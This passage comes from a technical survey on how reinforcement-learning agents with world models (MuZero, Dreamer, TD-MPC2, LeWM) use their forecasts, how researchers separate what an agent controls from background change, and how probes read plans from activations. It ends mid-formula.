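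TD-MPC2 also optimises action sequences in latent space, but it learns from reward. Its planner scores each sequence by adding the rewards the model predicts at each step to the value it predicts at the end. TD-MPC2 also trains a policy network, which supplies some of the sequences the planner considers. An action can therefore originate in the policy network and pass through the planner almost unchanged.

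| Agent | Networks that take an action as input | Network that outputs an action | Where the agent makes its choice | Forecasts at the moment of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Dynamics; in Atari, also representation | Prediction (policy prior) | Tally of first moves in the tree search | Yes |
| Dreamer | Memory | Actor | Inside the actor or the latent state it reads | No |
| TD-MPC2 | Predictor, reward and value networks | Policy network | Planner over action sequences | Yes |
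| LeWM | Predictor | None | Planner over action sequences | Yes |

### Decoding an action that the network was given

A latent state usually contains the agent's past actions, because it summarises a history that includes them. Dreamer's memory receives the previous action at every step. In Atari, MuZero's representation network receives the last 32 frames and the 32 actions that led to them, because an action in those games doesn't always have a visible effect. A probe that decodes an action from such a state may therefore have recovered one the agent already took rather than one it intends to take.

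The mistake is easy to make because agents often repeat their actions. Suppose the robot starts on square 1 with the door shut for six more ticks. It goes forward five times, waits once and goes forward again. A probe that always predicted a repeat of the previous action would get four of the six later actions right. It would miss the wait and the final step, the two actions that depend on the door. Testing a probe on the steps where the action changes exposes the problem. So does comparing it with a probe given only past actions, which is one of several controls that probes need.

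LeWM's encoder avoids the direct form of this problem because it receives no actions, though an image can still reveal the last action through its effects. LeWM's predictor and MuZero's dynamics network have a related problem. During planning, their activations contain whichever action the planner is trying out, and the agent never takes most of those actions.

*How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) addresses this problem in Cosmos Policy, a robot model that predicts the outcome of each candidate action. Some of the model's activations encode the candidate action and others encode the predicted frames, so the paper could compare them. When it removed everything that a probe of the action activations explained, the frame activations still held some information about which candidate would do best (0.11, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.17). In the reverse comparison, the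 action activations retained only 0.02, with an interval that included zero. The predicted frames therefore carried some information about consequences that the candidate action alone did not.

An action can also enter a network without affecting its predictions. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) describes a common training method in which the predictor has to match an encoding of what happened next. That encoding comes from a trajectory that already shows the action's effect, and the predictor can sometimes match it without using the action it receives. An arrow in an architecture diagram shows only that the predictor receives the action. To find out whether the predictor uses it, a researcher has to change the action and check whether the prediction changes.

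### Policies that bypass the model

A policy network can act well without relying on the model's predictions, even in an agent built around planning. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that their trained MuZero still played Atari well with a single simulation per move, which amounts to following the policy prior alone. They suggest that by the end of training the prior had learned to provide the benefits of search. More simulations helped slightly in Atari, up to about 100, whereas in Go the agent kept improving with searches far longer than those used in training.

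In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) examined what the model contributes. They trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The learned models predicted returns accurately a few steps ahead, but their errors grew with the number of steps and were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to take.

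To isolate the model, He et al. then replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, and the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but far less well than the same search with the task's true dynamics. When they restored the policy prior, planning beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. They conclude that the prior keeps the search among actions whose results the model can predict, and speculate that the model helps mainly by giving the agent a richer representation of values and policies.

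In the score that guides MuZero's search, the prior can outweigh the forecasts. Suppose the prior gives "forward" 0.9 and "wait" 0.08, while the forecast values are 0.4 for "forward" and 0.6 for "wait" on a scale from 0 to 1. An untried action starts with a value of zero, so the search does not try "wait" until its 36th simulation. It then chooses "wait" in every remaining simulation, but after 50 simulations it has chosen "forward" 35 times and "wait" 15 times, so the agent will probably go forward. With an equal prior, the search would have tried "wait" within its first few simulations.

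The complete MuZero agents, including the value network, still did substantially better with search than without it throughout training in all three environments. He and colleagues also report that Hamrick and colleagues had earlier found little benefit from planning at evaluation time in most domains, possibly because the policy was already close to the best one. How much an agent depends on its forecasts seems to vary with the task and the amount of training, so nobody can infer it from the agent's design.

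### High rewards with poor rollouts

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested whether successful agents have accurate models at all. Let $f(s,a)$ be the true next state, $r(s)$ the latent state that the agent assigns to a true state, and $\hat f$ the learned dynamics. They call a world model faithful if

$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s,a)) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

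and if $r$ assigns different latent states to different true states. In the corridor, applying the model's "forward" to the latent state for "square 4, three ticks left" should give the same vector as really moving forward and encoding the result. The condition on $r$ excludes a model that maps every situation to a single vector, which would satisfy the equation trivially.

To measure how nearly a model meets the equation, they replay a recorded series of actions inside it and compare the predicted latent state $\hat z_H$ after $H$ steps with the state $z_H$ that the agent infers from the real observations. They call the result latent rollout consistency, or LRC. It is an $R^2$ score for each coordinate of the latent state, weighted by how much that coordinate varies, which simplifies to

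$$\text{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \hat z_{e,H} \rVert^2}{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \bar z_H \rVert^2},$$

where $e$ runs over the recorded episodes and $\bar z_H$ is the average latent state at step $H$. A perfect model scores 100%. A model that always predicts the average scores zero, and a worse one scores below zero.

They applied this to DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM in three simple simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. They trained each model on each task from the true physical state and, separately, from images, with four random seeds per combination, for a total of 72 trained models. The test recordings came from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task.

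DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 often earned high rewards even though their rollouts became inaccurate within a few steps. On the cart task, a version of TD-MPC2 that received a single image and the true velocities earned 865 points, almost as many as the 878 earned by the version trained on the true state. But its LRC after 30 steps, less than a second of simulated time, was 5%, compared with 83% for the true-state version. By contrast, LeWM had an LRC of 96.7% after ten steps when working from images but earned only 151 points, because swinging the pole up takes coordinated actions over a longer period than it could predict well. LeWM has no policy network, so poor predictions directly lower its reward.

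Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest, but did not test, that the policy and value networks of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 hold predictive information of their own and compensate for the model's errors. The random test actions are another reason for caution, because these models may, like MuZero's, predict better along the paths the agent takes. The score also counts errors in parts of the latent state that no decision depends on. In a further experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner an exact simulator of the cart. When they added noise to the simulator's transitions, reward and LRC fell together. When they added noise to the encoder instead, reward could stay high while LRC collapsed.

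An agent's imagined future is a reason for its action only if the agent computed it beforehand and would have acted differently had it come out otherwise. LRC measures whether imagined futures come true, not whether the agent acts on them. A robot that bumps into the shut door because its planner forecast an open one has acted for a reason, even though the forecast was wrong. A researcher may decode an accurate forecast from the model of a Dreamer robot that goes through the open door, but the robot did not compute that forecast before moving. The architecture shows whether the agent computed a forecast before acting, but finding out whether the forecast affected the action requires an intervention.

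### Robots that predict the right future and make the wrong move

The gap between forecast and action is easiest to see in world action models, which are robot controllers that predict both a video of the future and the actions to take. According to *Fast-WAM* (2026), most either generate the video and actions together, or generate the video first and pass it to a module that works out the actions. In both designs, one could naturally read the video as the robot's plan.

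Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Foresight Actionable*, found that a robot could produce a plausible video of a task and still move incorrectly. In one example, the instruction was to put a banana in a box. The video showed the arm going to the banana, but much of the action module's attention was on the robot's other, stationary hand. To see what influenced the action, they replaced the video network's activations with zero or an average value, one location at a time, and measured how much the action changed. When they used the average value, the most influential location in the example they show was on a person in the background.

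Their design helps to explain this. The action module takes as input the video network's internal activations from a single pass over almost pure noise. The video that a researcher watches comes from further computation that the action does not depend on.

Qiu and colleagues then trained the video network so that its activations also resembled those of DINOv2, an image-recognition network that represents objects and surfaces more coherently. This method, called AGRA, raised a real humanoid robot's success rate from 34% to 80% in familiar conditions. The share of attention on the area where hand and object meet rose much less, from 23.8% to 26.7%, according to XPENG Robotics' project page, *Making Foresight Actionable*. The better features seem to have improved control in ways that barely show up in the attention maps.

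An agent may be unable to use its forecasts to choose good actions, even when the forecasts are informative. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) sampled several actions with their imagined outcomes and chose among them using scores for visual quality, physical consistency and task progress. Choosing by these scores achieved little of the improvement that a perfect choice among the same actions would have brought.

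### Replacing the predictions

Researchers can test whether an agent relies on its world model by corrupting or replacing the model's predictions, leaving the policy unchanged, and checking whether the action changes. With the robot on square 6 and the door open, a researcher could give the planner a forecast in which "forward" ends in a bump. If the robot relies on its forecasts, it should wait. A plausible false forecast makes a better test than random noise because it lets the researcher predict a particular change in the action, whereas noise can alter the action just by disrupting the computation. Both runs must use the same observation and random seeds.

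Where to intervene depends on the design. In MuZero, the researcher replaces the output of the dynamics network during the search and leaves the policy prior at the first step unchanged. In TD-MPC2 and LeWM, the researcher makes the replacement in the predictor while the planner compares action sequences. In Dreamer, corrupting the predictor at the moment of acting cannot change the action, since nothing uses its output then. Corrupting the memory will change the action, but it damages the policy's input, so it does not test the predictor's effect on the action.

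An unchanged action does not prove that the agent ignores its forecasts. In the MuZero example above, the search rated waiting higher, but a strong prior outweighed that rating. The test should therefore cover many situations, including some where the prior is nearly even, and should record the tally or the planner's scores as well as the final action.

He and colleagues came close to this test when they replaced the learned model with the true one and performance improved, but they also changed the rest of the search. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Utility-WAM*. They trained a single world action model to act with or without access to its predicted video, then ran both modes from the same starting states with the same random seeds. Access to the video raised the average success rate by 0.8 points on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks, and lowered it by 0.8 points on RoboTwin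 2.0, a set of 50.

The averages hid large effects on a few tasks. On RoboTwin, success changed by at most one point on 26 tasks, but fell by 54 points on pressing a stapler and by 34 on placing a can in a basket. On LIBERO's long tasks, the video raised success by 2.4 points. In the tasks where success fell sharply, the predicted future clearly influenced the robot's actions and made them worse. For the tasks that hardly changed, we can't tell from success rates whether the robot ignored the video or moved differently and succeeded anyway.

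Zhang and colleagues therefore also compare the actions themselves. If $r$ is the difference between an expert's action and the robot's action without the video, and $\Delta a$ is the change that the video causes, the reduction in squared error is

$$2\langle r, \Delta a \rangle - \lVert \Delta a \rVert^2,$$

averaged over the numbers that make up the action. Suppose the gripper should move 10 mm further. A video that adds 10 mm reduces the squared error by 100, one that adds 20 mm leaves it unchanged, and one that adds 30 mm increases it by 300. A large $\Delta a$ shows that the forecast affects the action, whether or not it helps.

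This experiment blocks the forecast rather than replacing it with a false one, and the network had been trained to act without any forecast. It shows what the video adds to a policy that can act without it, which is a weaker result than showing what the robot would do if given a false forecast. Zhang and colleagues then trained a correction for harmful changes and a gate that controls, before any video is generated, whether to generate one. The gated system skipped the video on 75.5% of RoboTwin queries, so the robot had no imagined future to act on in those cases. It succeeded 93.3% of the time, against 92.8% when it generated and corrected a video for every query.

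## Separating what the agent controls from what merely happens

In the corridor, the robot's position depends on what the robot does, while the door's timer runs down on its own. A variable is controlled if its later value depends on which action the agent takes, and exogenous if it changes independently of the agent's actions. The distinction narrows the search for a plan, because an agent can only plan to bring about things it can influence. The robot can plan to be on square 7 and can take the timer into account, but it cannot plan to change the timer. A latent state usually contains both kinds of variable, mixed with irrelevant details such as the flicker of the ceiling lamp.

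### Swapping the action

If the agent has an explicit world model, the most direct test is to run the model twice from the same latent state $z$, once with action $a$ and once with action $b$, and subtract the results:

$$\Delta_i(z; a, b) = \hat f_i(z, a) - \hat f_i(z, b).$$

Here $\hat f_i$ is the $i$-th number in the predicted next latent state. Dividing each difference by the amount that number normally varies makes the coordinates comparable. Suppose the robot's latent state stores its position, the ticks left and the brightness of the lamp:

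| | Position | Ticks left | Lamp brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Predicted after "forward" | 5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Predicted after "wait" | 4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Difference between the actions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three numbers change when the robot goes forward, but only the position depends on the choice. The test needs many starting states, because in some of them an action can have no effect. On square 6 with the door shut, "forward" and "wait" both leave the robot where it is.

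Trained networks rarely store one quantity per coordinate. Suppose the first coordinate were position plus ticks and the second were position minus ticks, so that "forward" led to (7, 3) and "wait" to (6, 2). Both coordinates would look controlled, even though the first minus the second is twice the number of ticks and equals 4 after either action. A better method is to treat the differences between the actions' outcomes as vectors and collect them over many states and pairs of actions. The agent cannot change any weighted sum of coordinates that is zero for all of these vectors, at least within one step.

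Some effects take longer. If a button opened the door three ticks after the robot pressed it, the door would differ between the two futures only at the third step. To detect such delayed effects, a researcher runs both futures for more steps, with the same later actions in each. But a model's errors accumulate over a rollout, as they did in DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2.

Random variation can be mistaken for the agent's control. If the model draws the lamp's next brightness at random, two runs will differ even when both use the same action. Using the same random seed for both runs helps, and so does averaging over many runs. If the random part has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4, while the difference between two averages of 200 runs has a standard deviation of 0.1. But an action may change how widely an outcome varies without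 changing its mean, so comparing averages can miss the agent's control. Comparing the full distributions of outcomes avoids that mistake.

### Doing nothing as the baseline

*Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) always uses inaction as one of the two actions. Its terms come from the biologist von Holst, who in 1954 distinguished the sensations an animal causes (reafference) from those caused by the outside world (exafference). Shaking a branch produces reafference and resting a hand on a branch in the wind produces exafference, but both stimulate the same receptors. In one of the early experiments, a fly inside a rotating striped cylinder turned to compensate for the moving stripes, but it did not do this when its own turning caused the same visual motion. When the experimenters rotated its head by 180 degrees, the fly began to spin as soon as it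 moved, because the correction for its own movement now had the wrong sign.

Wilkins and Stathis train a network $f(x, a)$ to predict how the observation $x$ will change after action $a$. They estimate the agent's own effect as

$$f(x, a) - f(x, \varnothing),$$

where $\varnothing$ is doing nothing, and the external effect as $f(x, \varnothing)$. The training loss compares the sum of the two estimates with the change that occurred. Since the two inaction terms cancel in that sum, training amounts to fitting an ordinary forward model, and the subtraction does all the separating.

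In the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the estimate of the agent's own effect included the chicken's movement but not the cars. In a three-dimensional scene, the agent stood on a rotating platform and could also turn its view. The method recovered both rotations even when they partly cancelled out in the image, although the platform's colour indicated which way it was about to turn. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, the method attributed gravity to the environment. Wilkins and Stathis contrast this with a walking robot's forward model, which was trained on flat ground and treated gravity as part of the robot's own effect. They expect that model would fail on Mars.

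They also show why the effect has to be estimated separately for each observation. In their example, an agent tries to step into a neighbouring space. It moves by 1 if the space is free and by 0 if it is occupied. If the space is free 70% of the time, the average effect is 0.7, but the agent never moves that distance.

Corcoll and Vicente had objected in an earlier paper that doing nothing also has effects. Wilkins and Stathis reply that those effects belong to the environment by definition. That convention works for separating the chicken from the cars, but less well for studying decisions, because waiting at a shut door is as much a choice as going forward. Comparing every pair of actions avoids having to pick a baseline action.

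### Control in the model and control in the world

The swap test shows what a model treats as controllable, which may differ from what the agent actually controls. Suppose engineers train a world model on recordings of a robot that keeps count of the timer. Whenever the door is shut, this robot waits on square 5 until one tick is left, so that it steps onto square 6 just as the door opens. The model receives only the current image and the action. In the recordings, a shut door always opens when the robot steps forward from square 5 and stays shut when it waits there. The model will learn that stepping forward opens the door, and a swap test will list the door as controlled.

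The timer causes the error because it influences both the robot's action and the next image but is hidden from the model. Statisticians call such a variable a confounder. Wilkins and Stathis rule out confounders by assuming that the agent acts only on what it currently observes. Engineers can remove the problem by giving the model the timer's count, or by recording a robot that sometimes acts at random, since that robot would bump into the door often enough to correct the model.

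To test control in the world itself, a researcher with a simulator can save a state $s$, take each action from it with the same random seed, and encode the results. With $f(s,a)$ for the true next state and $r$ for the agent's encoding of it, the difference is

$$r(f(s,a)) - r(f(s,b)).$$

Nobody can rewind a physical robot, so there the researcher has to take random actions in many similar states and compare averages.

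A learned world model can be wrong about what the agent controls. Predicting or explaining the agent's choices still requires knowing what the model treats as under the agent's control, because a planner acts on its forecasts even when they are wrong. Judging what the agent can do requires knowing what it controls in the actual environment.

### Guessing the action from what followed

Many agents have no separate forward model to run twice. Where researchers could train one, it would have to predict everything in the next observation, including the lamp. An inverse model avoids this by predicting the action from the states before and after it. Researchers train it together with an encoder, $\phi$, which compresses each observation. Since the lamp's flicker doesn't help predict the robot's action, the training objective doesn't favor keeping it in the encoding.

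However, predicting a single action from two consecutive states does not require an encoder to distinguish distant places. Suppose an agent moves left or right along a line of positions numbered 0 to 8 and stays put if it runs into either end. If the encoder keeps only the remainder after dividing the position by 3, positions 1, 4 and 7 all get code 1. A move to the right raises the code by one (with 2 wrapping round to 0), and a move to the left lowers it by one (with 0 wrapping round to 2). If the agent runs into an end, the code stays at 0 on the left and at 2 on the right. The inverse model can therefore identify every action perfectly from these codes.

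The effect of the merger shows up when we look three steps ahead. An agent that starts at position 4 and ends at 7 must have moved right first, and one that ends at 1 must have moved left first. Both end positions have code 1, so the first move can no longer be inferred from the code. With random moves, the agent ends at 1 or 7 a quarter of the time. Even if a predictor knew the agent started at 4, seeing the code instead of the end position itself would raise its average uncertainty about the first move from 0.69 to 0.94 bits. Training would therefore push the encoder to give 1 and 7 different codes.

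### AC-State

Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, turned this idea into a method called AC-State. It minimises

$$-\log P\big(a_t \mid \phi(x_t), \phi(x_{t+k}), k\big),$$

averaged over times $t$ and over gaps $k$ from 1 up to a maximum $K$. The inverse model sees an observation, a later observation and the number of steps between them, and it predicts only the first action. Often it cannot do so with certainty, because several routes lead to the same place.

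An encoder that copies the entire image would satisfy this objective. AC-State therefore looks for the encoder with the fewest distinct outputs among those that predict the action as well as possible. Lamb and colleagues approximate this with a bottleneck that adds noise to limit how much information gets through, then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a finite list of learned codes.

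The guarantee assumes that the state of the world splits into a part $s$ and a part $e$ that never interact:

$$P(s', e' \mid s, e, a) = T(s' \mid s, a)\, T_e(e' \mid e).$$

The part $s$ must have finitely many values and change deterministically, and the agent must be able to get from any value to any other within $D$ steps. Each observation must reveal the full state. The policy that collects the data must try every action in every $s$ and must not depend on $e$.

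Under these assumptions, Lamb and colleagues prove two results that hold in the limit of unlimited data. First, the best possible prediction of the action depends only on $s$, so the encoder can discard $e$ without making the prediction worse. Second, any encoder that merges different values of $s$ predicts less well, so the smallest encoder that predicts optimally recovers $s$ exactly.

Lamb and colleagues include in $s$ both the variables the agent controls and anything that affects that control, such as an obstacle in the way of a robot arm. The corridor's timer therefore belongs in $s$, because it determines whether "forward" works from square 6. A researcher who wants only what the robot can change still has to run a swap test on $s$.

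Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State on a real robot arm that moved at random among nine positions for six hours, producing 14,000 samples. A television, flashing lights, toy drinking birds and people moved in the background. They checked how well each method's latent state revealed the arm's true position and how much its implied transitions differed from the real ones.

| Method | Accuracy of arm position | Error in transitions |
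|---|---|---|
| AC-State | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| One-step inverse model | 86.8% | 16.6% |
| Contrastive learning | 33.1% | 66.1% |
| Predicting the next image | 21.3% | 76.4% |
| Compressing the image (autoencoder) | 20.8% | 82.2% |

The one-step model discarded the television but merged three positions in the middle row of the grid, the same kind of error as in the line example. The autoencoder merged positions that looked alike.

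In another experiment, the image showed nine mazes, each with its own agent moving at random. Lamb and colleagues gave AC-State the actions of one agent, and after 3,000 samples it had learned that agent's position almost perfectly while ignoring the other eight. In a harder version, a third of all actions sent the agent back to its starting point. Exploring with its own learned states, AC-State reached all 68 states of the maze within 25,000 samples, whereas random exploration reached at most a quarter of them. The method needed spare codes to represent the states. The error in transitions was 4.4% with 70 codes for the 68 states, and zero with 80.

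### Loops and clocks

Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found a gap in the proof. The proof assumes that, for any two states, the agent can reach both from some third state in the same number of steps, and that this number is at most $D$. The comparison of positions 7 and 1 relied on such a state, position 4. But the number can exceed $D$. Levine and colleagues show that it is at most $2D^2 + D$ if it is finite, and they construct environments in which AC-State needs a horizon on the order of $D^2$.

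Sometimes no such state exists. In one of their examples, a junction leads into a left loop and a right loop. Each loop has two stops before it returns to the junction, and the agent's choice matters only at the junction. AC-State has to distinguish the left loop from the right to tell which way the agent turned, but it never has to distinguish a loop's first stop from its second, so it merges them. The resulting model cannot predict when the agent will be back at the junction, even if AC-State uses a longer horizon.

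Their method, ACDF, also requires that the current code and the action suffice to predict the next code. In the railway example, the two stops must then have different codes, because one leads to another stop and the other leads to the junction. On an image-based task with this kind of regular cycle, AC-State learned a usable encoder in 1 of 20 training runs and ACDF in 19 of 20. On a version of the nine-maze task, both methods succeeded every time.

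Levine and colleagues call these failures edge cases, because a single state in which the agent can stay put should be enough for AC-State to succeed with $K = D$. On the line from 0 to 8, the agent can stay put at the walls. In the corridor, the timer repeats every ten ticks, so a combination of position and timer can recur only after a multiple of ten ticks. AC-State's guarantee would therefore not cover the corridor even if the camera showed the timer.

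Lamb and colleagues illustrate the one-step failure with a ring of six squares and a code that merges opposite squares. Every move on this ring takes the agent from an odd-numbered square to an even one or back. The agent therefore cannot influence whether its square is odd or even, which depends only on the starting square and the time. It does control its position modulo 3, which the supposedly wrong code keeps. Opposite squares differ only in whether they are odd or even, so arguably a multi-step objective should not separate them, and it would not if the agent moved at random.

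### Separating one controlled variable from another

AC-State assigns a code to each state as a whole. For a robot that moves around and carries a key, the code would not have identifiable parts for the robot's position and the key. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2026) aims to separate these with Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF).

They explain the idea with a desk lamp that has a power switch and a colour switch. Left alone, the lamp occasionally turns off or changes colour by itself. ACF compares the probability of each outcome after an action with its probability after doing nothing ($a_0$):

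$$\log \frac{T(x' \mid x, a)}{T(x' \mid x, a_0)} = \log \frac{T(s'_j \mid s, a)}{T(s'_j \mid s, a_0)}.$$

Here $x$ is the image, $s$ is the underlying state and $s_j$ is the one factor that the action affects. All the other factors behave the same way with or without the action, so they cancel. Suppose the lamp is on and would go off by itself with probability 0.01, while pressing the power switch turns it off with probability 0.99. Then "off" is 99 times as likely after the press as without it, whether the light was about to be warm or cold.

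ACF trains a network to distinguish transitions that follow each action from transitions that follow doing nothing, using a sum of separate terms, one per latent variable. It also trains the network to predict the next latent state and to infer the action. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that this recovers the true factors, up to relabelling and rescaling each one, if every factor has some action that changes its behaviour and each action affects at most one learned variable at a time. Whether the second condition holds depends on the solution training finds, and they conjecture that the comparisons push the network towards satisfying it.

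They tested ACF on images from four simple environments. The scores below, where 1 is perfect, measure how much of each true factor a single learned variable captures, after correcting for what the other true factors would predict. GCL is a standard contrastive method, DMS looks for sparse dependencies between variables, and Markov combines forward and inverse prediction but is not designed to separate factors.

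| Environment | ACF | GCL | DMS | Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid2D: an agent on a grid | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| FourRooms: an agent that also turns | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Taxi: a taxi that carries passengers | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| DoorKey: an agent, a key and a door | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

FourRooms is hard for the other methods because the effect of "forward" depends on which way the agent is facing. In Taxi, a passenger moves only with the taxi, so their positions are hard to separate. In DoorKey, the door's location is fixed within each episode, and nothing in ACF encourages a separate variable for something the agent cannot move. ACF may also not separate the factors cleanly in DoorKey, where its worst score for a learned variable carrying information about the wrong factor was 0.71, compared with 0.46 for GCL.

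In a DoorKey ablation, removing the comparison with doing nothing lowered the score from 0.57 to 0.51, with overlapping confidence intervals, while removing the prediction of the next latent state lowered it to 0.20, so the comparison may not be the most important ingredient. Still, the separation seems useful for planning. In Taxi, planners did better with ACF's variables than with the other learned representations, though worse than with variables designed by an expert. GCL's models had slightly lower prediction errors but led to worse plans. ACF assumes that an action's effects are visible immediately, which would exclude the delayed button.

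### Actions inferred from video

The methods described so far need a record of the agent's actions, and most video has none. A latent action model is meant to infer the actions from the video itself. An inverse model takes two consecutive frames, $o$ and $o'$, and produces a short vector $z$, the latent action. A forward model then reconstructs $o'$ from $o$ and $z$. Because $z$ is too small to hold a whole frame, the hope is that it will encode whatever changed between the two frames, and that the agent's action caused the change.

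Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, worked out what happens when both models are linear. They write the next frame as

$$o' = o + q + \varepsilon,$$

where $q$ is the change the agent causes and $\varepsilon$ is every other change, including those that other agents cause. If neither is correlated with the current frame, training is equivalent to principal component analysis on $q + \varepsilon$, which keeps the directions with the largest variance. With no outside changes and enough room in $z$, the model recovers the action without ever seeing one. But suppose the robot's movement has a variance of 1 in one direction, a passing shadow has a variance of 4 in another, and $z$ is a single number. Then $z$ will encode the shadow, because leaving it out would cost four times as much.

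Zhang and colleagues also found that the latent action captures less of the agent's effect when the agent's actions depend on what it sees. The forward model can already predict part of the action from the current frame, so $z$ doesn't have to encode that part. In the extreme case of an expert whose every action follows from the current frame, only outside changes are left for $z$ to encode. Random behaviour is therefore better training data than skilled behaviour, which is a drawback for methods that learn from videos of experts.

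In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested latent action learning on four simulated walking and running tasks with background videos, a shaking camera and changing colours. A standard latent action model, LAPO, did badly. They improved it by looking several steps ahead, enlarging the latent action $z$ from 128 numbers to 8,192, predicting compact features instead of pixels, and randomly shifting and rotating the images. These changes made a linear probe eight times better at recovering the true actions from the latent actions.

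Nikulin and colleagues argue that an inverse model cannot distinguish the agent's effects from noise, so the best it can do is encode everything that changed. The enlarged vector $z$ therefore contains the true action along with the background, and a probe can recover the action even though $z$ does not separate the two. A policy trained on these latent actions was only slightly better than one trained directly on the few available action labels. When they used labels for 2.5% of the data while training the latent action model itself, performance rose by a factor of 4.2 on average, to 44% of what full labels would have given.

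*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used its own swap to show that the background leaks into $z$. The researchers paired recordings of a robot arm with altered copies in which a different, simulated robot made the same movement. They gave the inverse model the original current frame and the altered next frame, then ran the forward model on the original current frame and the resulting $z$. The prediction resembled the altered robot, though it should have shown the original one if $z$ encoded only the movement. On a standard measure of image similarity, the prediction was 7.3 decibels worse than usual when compared with the original next frame, but only 1.9 decibels worse when compared with the altered one.

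Lee and colleagues prove that, in the linear case, the best solution always lets some background information into $z$, because the forward model has to reconstruct the background and can only learn about it through $z$. The amount depends on how often the background changes and how strongly the image encoder responds to those changes. Researchers can't stop people from walking past a camera, but they can reduce the second factor by using an encoder that responds mainly to the robot and the objects it handles, or by training $z$ to stay the same when the same action occurs against different backgrounds.

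Other researchers want to avoid action labels altogether. *Segment to Focus* (2026) reports that contamination persists despite larger latent vectors, multi-step inverse models and altered images, and seeks a remedy that leaves the architecture unchanged. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025) uses recordings of two agents that behave differently in the same kind of environment. The background follows the same rules in both sets of recordings, so a consistent difference in what happens next points to something the agents control.

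### One's own actions and everyone else's

Other agents are the hardest part of the background to exclude, because their movements look like actions. In a video of two identical robots, nothing marks one of them as the agent, and a latent action model will mostly encode whichever robot changes the image more. Action labels solved this problem in the nine mazes, but the other agents in those mazes moved at random. If a second robot in a parallel corridor runs the same policy and has a door on the same timer, it will step forward whenever the first robot does. An inverse model can then infer the first robot's action from the second robot's position, and a small encoder might keep only the second robot's position.

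A swap test in the real environment distinguishes the two. If the first robot waits when it would have gone forward, the second still goes forward. A third robot that follows the first would also stop, perhaps a tick later, so the first robot does control its position.

An inverse model can also pick up the causes of an action. If the robot sets off whenever a green lamp lights up, the lamp in the earlier image predicts the action just as accurately as the movement in the later image, so the encoder will keep the lamp, although the robot has no influence over it. This is why AC-State requires a policy that ignores $e$. When Lamb and colleagues let the agent pursue goals in order to explore, they had it begin each trip with one random action and trained the inverse model to predict only that action, which neither a lamp nor another robot can predict.

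### Effects of a decision

Methods such as AC-State and swap tests do not identify an agent's decisions. The robot arm in AC-State's best-known experiment moved at random, so the data contained no decisions. In a swap test, the researcher supplies both actions, so the result does not depend on which one the agent would have chosen.

A controlled variable is an effect of the decision. The robot's position on the next tick depends on its choice, and its current position reflects its past choices. The stored position therefore fails the test of fulfilment, as the stored location of the charger did.

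If the robot's network represents the robot's plan, it may do so as a list of actions or as future values of a variable the robot controls, such as the square it will occupy three ticks from now. The number of ticks left at that time is just as easy to forecast, but the robot's decisions don't affect it.

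## Reading intended actions out of activations with probes

Researchers can use probes to look for a robot's plan whether the network stores it as actions or as future positions. To train a probe, they record the network's activations together with what the robot goes on to do. Probes trained this way easily get high scores, but the scores are hard to interpret because a probe can predict the robot's actions even from a network that holds no plan.

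### From a label to a score

The researcher first chooses a label, the quantity the probe has to predict. If the label is the next action, a linear probe applied just before the output would only recover the network's own action scores. Using an action several steps later avoids this. An intended effect, such as the square the robot will occupy in three ticks, suits a network that stores plans as places. The Sokoban probes in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* use labels of this kind. The label can also be an action value, as in *Represented but Not Used* (2026), where a linear probe predicts the values of four movements from a language model's activations.

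The layer matters too, and researchers usually try several. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained a separate probe for each layer of a language model and each of several distances ahead in the text. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) looked for subgoals in every layer of a six-layer network at successive stages of training. The probes became less accurate once the network passed 100,000 training steps, so further training can make a variable harder to read.

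The activations also have to come from before the action leaves any trace in the input. For a language model that reasons in words, what a probe finds also depends on whether the activations come from before or after the reasoning. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that activations from before the reasoning held more information about the surroundings and about longer plans, while those from after it were more focused on the next action.

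A linear probe for actions computes

$$P(\text{action} \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

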